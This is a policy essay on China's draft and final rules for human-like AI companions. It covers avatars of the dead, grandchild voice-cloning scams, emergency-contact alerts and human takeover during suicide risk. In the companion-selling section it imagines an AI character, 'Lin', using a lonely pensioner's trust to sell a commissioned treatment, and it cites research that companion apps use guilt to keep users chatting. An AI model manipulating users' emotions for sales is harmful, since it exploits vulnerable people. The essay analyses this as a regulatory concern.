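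A dead person can't give or withdraw consent. 段, 王 and colleagues report that the draft includes rules on using the personality interests of the dead, such as their name, likeness and reputation. The Civil Code already lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents take legal action if someone violates these interests. It doesn't rank the three, so it doesn't settle a dispute between a widow who wants an avatar of her husband and a daughter who finds it degrading. Super Brain's practice of asking "family members" for consent doesn't settle such disputes either.

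Article 13 of the digital human draft would most help a mother in the dead son's case. Huang Chunlin explains that it requires a conspicuous label containing the words "digital human" in the display area for as long as the figure appears. If she could read the label and knew what it meant, the "well-intentioned lie" would be very hard to keep up. But an 85-year-old woman with poor eyesight might mistake it for the name of the video app. A spoken notice at the start of each call would suit her better.

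The fines in Article 24 follow the same scale as those in the final Measures, up to 200,000 yuan.

The public consultation ended on 6 May, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. The rules were still a draft on 5 August, when Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, urged the authorities to bring them into force soon (*构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, 2026). Chen sees virtual humans as a possible source of emotional support for older people, but also as a new and well-hidden tool for defrauding them.

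Courts can already act against some simulations of relatives. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that prohibit using AI to create or distribute a recognisable copy of another person, including a cloned face or voice, without that person's consent. Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) traces this approach to a Beijing Internet Court ruling of April 2024, the country's first on an AI-generated voice. A son whose family copied his voice without asking him could therefore sue. His mother, who hears the copy, has a weaker position because the rule protects the person whose voice was copied.

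## Scams against elderly people and the duty to alert an emergency contact

Elderly people can lose money to AI in two ways. A criminal can use it to imitate a grandson's voice on the phone and ask for cash, or a companion service can use an elderly user's trust to sell her things she doesn't need. The CAC's draft binds companies that offer human-like AI to the public, so it applies mainly to companion services and does little about phone scammers. Its emergency rules could still help the target of a phone scam if she tells a companion app that she is about to send money.

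### Calls in a grandchild's voice

In April 2025, a woman surnamed Ding in Huangshi, Hubei province, answered her landline and heard what sounded like her grandson crying. He said he had injured a classmate and that the boy's father would come to her home to collect money. The man who came, surnamed Wu, phoned the supposed grandson again so she could hear him, and left with 20,000 yuan. He took the same amount from two other grandparents in the city that day.

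CCTV News's *“耳听为虚” AI拟声骗局已让多名老人上当受骗* (2025) reports that a friend had found Wu the job of collecting cash, which paid at least 1,500 yuan a day. He left the money in an out-of-the-way place and didn't know who picked it up. A local court convicted him of fraud in November 2025 and sentenced him to two years and one month in prison, although he had repaid all 60,000 yuan. The callers worked from abroad, and the police investigation continued after his conviction.

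The evidence that the callers cloned the voices is indirect. The judge, Xiang Shuqing, inferred it because the real grandsons had not phoned, but that proves only that someone impersonated them. People can mistake a sobbing young man on a landline for their grandson, and fraudsters posed as relatives long before software could copy a voice. Cloning is still plausible, because all three victims recognised the voice and copying one takes very little audio. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer quoted in *Grandparents top AI swindlers' list* (Cao, 2026), says a few seconds of speech from a short video are enough.

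Cao also describes a Beijing woman surnamed Zhang, who handed over 80,000 yuan in late 2025 after a similar call. The caller rang again the next day and asked for another 30,000. She then talked to her family and phoned her grandson's mobile. Beijing police detained eight suspects. Gao Shan, of the city's police, said that such gangs obtain personal information illegally and prefer landlines, which usually don't display the caller's number. The state magazine Banyuetan's *“孙子”成了数字人，视频里哭碎心* (2026) describes a video scam in which an AI-generated "grandson" weeps and begs for money to pay compensation.

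Court cases can't show how often older people recognise a fake voice, because someone who hangs up never becomes a victim. Wang Bin, a senior judge at the Supreme People's Court, told Cao that scams using copied faces and voices succeed more often than traditional ones, but the article gives no rates. *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026), from AARP, the American organisation for older people, makes a similar claim about AI scams in general.

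A fair test would have to reproduce the conditions of a scam call. A grandmother who answers the phone has no reason to suspect a fake voice, unlike laboratory participants, who know that some of the recordings they hear are fake. The line may be poor, her hearing may have declined, and the story frightens her. Researchers would need to play older participants cloned voices of their own relatives over a telephone and compare a calm message with an urgent one.

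In July 2026 a woman in Minhou, Fujian province, identified in the local press as Shao, received a call in an AI imitation of her grandson's voice. The caller said the police were investigating him, asked for 60,000 yuan to settle the matter, with 20,000 in advance, and told her to keep it secret. After an officer stopped her at the bank, she said the voice had been exactly like her grandson's. Yet in Fuzhou Daily's *“外孙”来电竟是AI模拟 闽侯公安快速拆穿骗局* (2026), police still advise readers to listen for broken sentences, background noise and a stiff tone. Better software will remove these flaws, but police also recommend phoning the relative on his usual number, which works however good the copy is.

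### What the official figures count

The main official totals do not separate voice cloning from other fraud. In 2025 the police investigated 6,847 fraud cases and 551 illegal fundraising cases in the "elderly-care field", according to 民政部、全国老龄办's *2025年度国家老龄事业发展公报*, the government's annual bulletin on ageing. That category seems to cover schemes linked to care homes and pensions, so it may not include scams in which a caller impersonates a grandson. China had 323 million people aged 60 or over at the end of that year, so 6,847 cases are too few to account for all fraud against them.

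The bulletin also reports a campaign against false advertising of medicines and health products to older people. Market regulators opened 6,175 cases in 2025 and collected about 104 million yuan in fines and confiscated gains, or roughly 17,000 yuan a case.

According to police figures, telecom and online fraud cases in Beijing with victims aged 60 or over fell by 78.4% in the first five months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and losses fell by 77.9%. Yang (2026), in *Telecom and online fraud increasingly targeting seniors and students*, reports the percentages but not the number of cases. In April, however, Gao had described a surge in calls from fake grandchildren. Both statements could be true if these calls were a small but growing part of a shrinking total.

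In China, 66% of fraud cases now start with contact through social media, livestreams, games and other online platforms rather than by telephone, according to Yang (2026), in *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged*. That figure covers victims of all ages, and it may well be different for older people with landlines.

### The rules that reach the caller

Wu went to prison under Article 266 of the Criminal Law, which covers fraud in general. Chinese courts concluded more than 159,000 telecom fraud cases between 2021 and 2025 and convicted about 338,000 people, as Cao (2026) reports in *Telecom fraud crackdown yields gains*. Wang Bin says the courts also punish those who develop and sell tools for copying faces and voices, and those who sell personal information. Organisers abroad are harder to reach, although other countries have handed China about 58,000 fraud suspects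 since 2025.

The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of 2022 regulates the companies that fraudsters need, such as phone operators, banks and internet platforms. The industry ministry inspects how telecoms and internet companies apply it. Since 2025 the authorities have intercepted 3.6 billion scam calls and stopped or frozen payments worth 217 billion yuan. Fraudsters have responded by asking for cash and gold, which suggests the controls on transfers are working but also means a bank clerk may be the last person who can intervene.

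Xu, the lawyer, would like banks, payment services and mobile operators to delay transfers by customers over 65 or 70, so that staff have time to check the recipient. A delay would help someone who pays by phone, but it would not have helped Ding, who gave the cash to a man at her door.

China's deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, require labels on synthetic content and checks on users' identities, as Latham & Watkins note. More detailed labelling rules and a matching technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025. These rules can help the police trace someone who used a lawful voice app. They do little against a gang abroad that runs its own software, and someone listening on a landline can't see a written label or detect a marker hidden in a sound file.

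The CAC's draft adds almost no protection against scams on elderly people. A fraudster who phones selected victims is not offering a service to the public, so Article 2 does not cover the call. Article 7 applies to people who "use" human-like AI services as well as those who provide them, so anyone who used a companion app to cheat people would break it. But the penalties in Article 29 apply only to providers, and a user who commits fraud already faces prison.

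### When the companion does the selling

Older people also lose money to sellers they have come to like. Beijing police recently detained 31 suspects from a chain of 20 shops that attracted older residents with free massages and cheap foot therapy. Staff then introduced supposed experts, who invented illnesses and sold "detox" treatments for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each. More than 400 people lost over 30 million yuan, an average of about 75,000 yuan each.

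A companion app could do the same with far fewer employees. Suppose a 74-year-old man has chatted every evening for a year with an AI character called Lin, and has told it about his stomach trouble and his late wife. Lin says it is worried about him and recommends a 12,000-yuan course of treatment from a company that pays the app's provider a commission.

Article 7 of the draft, which bans misleading users or setting "emotional traps" for them, could apply here. If the treatment is useless, Lin's advice is misleading and the case is fairly simple. If it is a genuine treatment at a normal price, the regulator would have to show that Lin's worry was an emotional trap and that buying the treatment was unreasonable. The draft defines neither "emotional trap" nor "unreasonable". A practical test is whether the companion makes its affection depend on a purchase, for instance by becoming cold when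 he refuses. An inspector could test for this by posing as a lonely pensioner.

The same article bans false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour. That would cover a "lifetime" membership sold on the promise that Lin will always be there, if the company knew it might close the service within a year. The final Measures omit this item. Their rule on manipulation, in Article 8, applies only if the manipulation also harms the user's lawful rights and interests. Losing 12,000 yuan on a useless treatment should meet that condition.

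Outsiders can also use a companion app to cheat people, for example by creating a friendly character that sends users to a fake investment site. Article 8 of the draft is more relevant to these scams. It requires providers to set up a system against telecom and online fraud but doesn't specify what the system must do. A sensible one would check user-made characters for payment links and keep records for the police. The final Measures no longer list anti-fraud systems among a provider's duties, but the omission probably matters less than it seems because the 2022 anti-fraud law still applies to internet companies. Article 31 of both texts also leaves sector rules in place, so a companion that sold wealth products would have to comply with financial regulation.

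None of the victims described above lost money through a companion app. The case for these articles rests on an analogy with the Beijing shops and on De Freitas and colleagues' finding that companion apps use guilt to keep people talking. Such apps can presumably also make users feel guilty about not paying, but the farewell experiments did not test that.

The draft's ban on simulating an elderly user's relatives would have done little to stop the scam calls. It might have kept some companies from collecting relatives' voice recordings, which thieves could steal, but callers can get the voice samples they need from short videos. The ban would have removed the most persuasive seller, a copy of the user's son, from companion apps. An invented friend such as Lin could still have recommended the treatment, unless a regulator enforced Article 7.

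### The emergency steps in the draft

Articles 11 and 13 of the draft set out what a provider must do when a user is in danger:

1. At registration, the provider requires minors and elderly users to give details of a guardian or emergency contact.
2. If it finds a high risk to a user's life, health or property, it sends a prepared reply that comforts the user, encourages her to seek help and offers professional assistance.
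3. If a user explicitly states an intention of suicide or self-harm, a human employee takes over the conversation and the provider tries to reach the guardian or emergency contact.
4. If an elderly user's life, health or property is in danger while she is using the service, the provider promptly notifies her emergency contact. It also offers her psychological support or a way to reach emergency help.

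Article 11 makes an emergency contact compulsory for elderly users, but under Article 13 providers only have to "guide" them to name one. If a contact is compulsory, someone who has outlived her family and friends either has to make one up or can't register, although she may need a companion more than most.

The human takeover applies to users of every age, but the draft requires providers to collect contacts only from minors and elderly users. If a 40-year-old says he is going to kill himself, the provider may therefore have nobody to call. Article 13 also loosely describes the danger as harm to "life and health and property", which could mean that an alert requires all three at once. That reading would exclude nearly every scam, so the CAC almost certainly meant any one of them.

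### Whether a person should take over the conversation

Singer and Sheehan report that Jeremy Daum objects to the takeover because a stranger's sudden appearance could make the crisis worse. The user may have turned to an AI because she couldn't bear to tell a person. She would also learn during the crisis that the company's staff can read what she writes. She might close the app, and other users who heard about it might avoid mentioning suicide.

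In *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, Sofi (2026) defends the requirement as a duty of care. He argues that a company selling emotional conversation on a large scale should employ people to handle the crises that arise in it. He criticises the usual American method, in which software detects certain phrases and displays a hotline number, because users can word their distress so that the filter misses it. Companions also tend to agree with and affirm the user, while a therapist in a crisis has to give firm instructions and challenge distorted thinking.

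The second criticism supports a takeover better than the first. A trained person can ask whether the user has a plan and whether anyone is nearby, and can contradict her when a companion would sympathise. But that person steps in only after software has detected the danger, so a user whose wording the filter misses never reaches them. Sofi also accepts that false alarms can do harm, as when a filter mistakes "I'm dying of embarrassment" for a call for help. The draft reduces that risk by requiring an explicit statement.

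Small companies would find it hard to staff human takeovers. Sofi cites an estimate that Chinese apps for AI social interaction had 70.3 million active users by November 2025. If one in 10,000 of them needed a takeover each day (an invented rate), the industry would handle about 7,000 conversations daily, which at half an hour each would fill about 440 eight-hour shifts. Large companies could share that work easily enough, but a developer with ten employees would struggle to have someone ready at 3 a.m. The draft also doesn't require training, and an untrained moderator reading from a script could do more harm than the chatbot.

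A provider could have a human take over and still avoid most of the shock by announcing the change, explaining who is joining and letting the companion stay until the user is ready. Nothing in Article 11 prevents this. OpenAI uses people less visibly. Its systems and trained reviewers may notify a teenager's linked parents in cases of acute distress, and in rare cases the police, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). This keeps a stranger from suddenly appearing in the chat, but users may still discover that strangers can read it. Daum's objection therefore supports handling the takeover carefully more than it supports leaving an explicit threat of suicide to a chatbot.

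### A call from a "grandson"

Suppose a 76-year-old woman called Guo lives alone and talks to a companion app every evening. One day at noon, she tells the app that her grandson has just phoned in tears because he hurt someone in a car accident. She says she is about to transfer her savings of 80,000 yuan to him, and that he begged her not to tell his parents. Her son, the boy's father, is her emergency contact.

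Guo may tell only the app about this. Callers tell their victims to keep the matter from their families, as Shao's caller did, but Guo may not feel that talking to an app breaks her promise. This is an advantage of placing the duty on a companion app. A bank clerk sees only a customer who wants her money and may refuse to explain why. In October 2026, a woman surnamed Li avoided a clerk's questions when she wanted to withdraw 300,000 yuan in Changzhou, Jiangsu province.

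The provider must first notice the danger. A single message from Guo contains most of the usual signs of a scam: an accident, a large sum, great urgency and a request for secrecy. A modern language model should recognise this pattern much more easily than dependence. It can't verify that the caller is really the grandson, because it hasn't heard the call and young men do have car accidents. But it doesn't have to, since a phone call to the grandson would settle the question in a minute.

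The draft requires the provider to act when it "discovers" a danger, but does not clearly require it to look for scams. The first paragraph of Article 11 deals with emotions and dependence, so a duty to look for scams would have to come from the anti-fraud system in Article 8, whose content the draft leaves open. If Guo wrote only that she was going to the bank, her message would give the provider no sign of a scam.

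A prepared reply such as "I can hear how worried you are, please seek help" would comply with Article 11 but waste the few minutes available. An ordinary companion might do worse and praise her for being such a loving grandmother. A useful reply would tell her to hang up and call her grandson on the number in her own address book, as the Changzhou police advise in 紫牛新闻's *这帮“孙子”又双叒来了！常州民警接力守住38万养老钱* (2026). She might refuse, just as Li refused to phone her grandson even with a police officer beside her.

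The provider must then notify Guo's son. The Changzhou case suggests how much this could help. When Li refused, the police phoned her son, who confirmed that the boy was at school and had not been in an accident. It still took an hour to persuade her. Three days later, officers in the same city stopped two more grandmothers from handing over a combined 80,000 yuan. The police chose to publicise these successes, so we can't tell from them how often such a call works, but they show why a relative's word can be more useful than a warning.

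The alert has to reach the emergency contact quickly, but the draft requires only that the provider act "promptly". Zhang in Beijing paid her 80,000 yuan on the afternoon of the call. If Guo's provider sends her son a text message and he reads it after work, the money will already be gone. An automatic phone call that repeats until he answers would be much better.

The draft is less clear about how much the provider may tell him. Article 14's limits on sharing conversations apply to him too, and the duty to alert him may not count as the legal basis they require. The simplest solution is to ask for Guo's agreement when she names her son as her contact. Otherwise, the provider could send a message that doesn't quote her: "Your mother may be about to lose a large sum of money. Please ring her now."

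After that, stopping the transfer depends on the son, because the provider can't block it and Article 13 doesn't require the provider to tell the bank or the police. In Minhou, by contrast, an officer went to the bank after an alert from the anti-fraud platform and helped Shao reach her daughter and then her real grandson. Providers could pass urgent cases to the same system. The police would then learn about some private family matters that were not scams, so providers should report only clear and imminent cases.

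### When the contact is the danger

Guo was lucky in her choice of contact. Another woman might have named the nephew who does her shopping, then told the companion one evening that he keeps pressing her to move her savings into his account "for safety" and that she is going to do it the next day. Read literally, Article 13 would require the provider to notify the nephew. He would find out that she has been talking about him, and he could take away her phone before she told anyone else.

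The draft makes no exception for cases where the emergency contact is the person exploiting the user, and it names no one else to alert. Children with a violent guardian face the same problem. If an elderly user describes being exploited by her nephew, the provider could notice that he is also her emergency contact, withhold the alert and offer her the number of the police or a legal aid office. But if she says only that she is moving her savings to a safer account, neither software nor a human reviewer could tell that he is behind it.

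A second contact from outside the household would help, because the nephew would have to control both. Users could also name one person for medical emergencies and another for money, because in many families the daughter who lives nearby is the right person to call about a fall but has an interest in the inheritance. But not everyone has two people to name. According to Just Security, more than half of China's older people live in "empty nests", which generally means their children have moved out.

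Alerts can also do harm when there is no scam. A competent woman of 70 may lend 50,000 yuan to a friend her children dislike, and she is entitled to do so without telling them. If the app alerts her daughter, it reveals a private decision and may start a quarrel. The provider could avoid many of these mistakes by first asking the woman whether it may contact someone. It should skip that question only when the loss seems imminent and the story resembles a known scam, as Guo's does. The draft doesn't distinguish between these situations.

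### What the final Measures changed

The final Measures spread the emergency duties over all users and made them less specific.

| | Draft | Final Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact details | Required from minors and elderly users (Article 11) | Necessary details, such as age and a guardian or emergency contact, from all users (Article 12) |
| Comforting replies | For high risks to life, health or property, from prepared templates (Article 11) | For extreme emotions (Article 13) |
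| Stated intention of suicide | Human takeover and call to the contact (Article 11) | "Necessary" intervention and call to the contact (Article 13) |
| Financial danger | Alert to an elderly user's contact (Article 13) | Intervention and alert for any user who faces or has suffered a major loss (Article 13) |

Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) lists the removal of the mandatory human takeover among several changes that made rigid requirements more flexible. Providers may still use human staff, and in some cases "necessary" intervention may be impossible without them. But a provider could also argue that an automatic reply and a message to the emergency contact were enough. The draft would have required providers to report on human takeovers in their safety assessments. Under Article 23 of the final Measures, the assessments cover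 "intervention management" instead, so a regulator can still find out whether staff were on duty.

The wider alert is an improvement. Under the draft, Guo's provider had to notify her son only because she was elderly, and it might not have known her age. Article 13 now applies to users of any age, so it also protects a 45-year-old man who tells his AI companion that he is about to send his savings to a woman he has never met. Covering losses that have already happened is also sensible, because fraudsters come back to the same victims. An alert on the evening after Zhang paid 80,000 yuan might have brought in her family before the caller asked for 30,000 more.

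The loss must now be "major", but the Measures give no figure. Ding lost twenty thousand yuan, which might be minor for a retired executive but several years' pension for a retired farmer. A provider usually doesn't know a user's savings, so it would be safer to judge by whether the user's story fits the pattern of a scam than by the sum.

The final text still requires providers to contact the guardian or emergency contact, even if that person, such as a nephew, is causing the loss. The general duty to take "necessary" measures gives a careful provider some room to offer other help, but it doesn't clearly excuse the provider from notifying that person.

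A provider that ignores a scam also risks little. The larger fine in Article 30 applies only to harm to life or health, so the maximum fine for a purely financial loss is 100,000 yuan.

Many older people will never benefit from Article 13, because they use ordinary assistants rather than AI companions. If Chen Xiulan, the retired teacher in Changchun, told her smart speaker or her phone's assistant that her grandson had phoned for money, the final Measures probably wouldn't require the company to do anything. Yet she would need the same warning as Guo, and any assistant that can answer questions about blood pressure tablets could give it.
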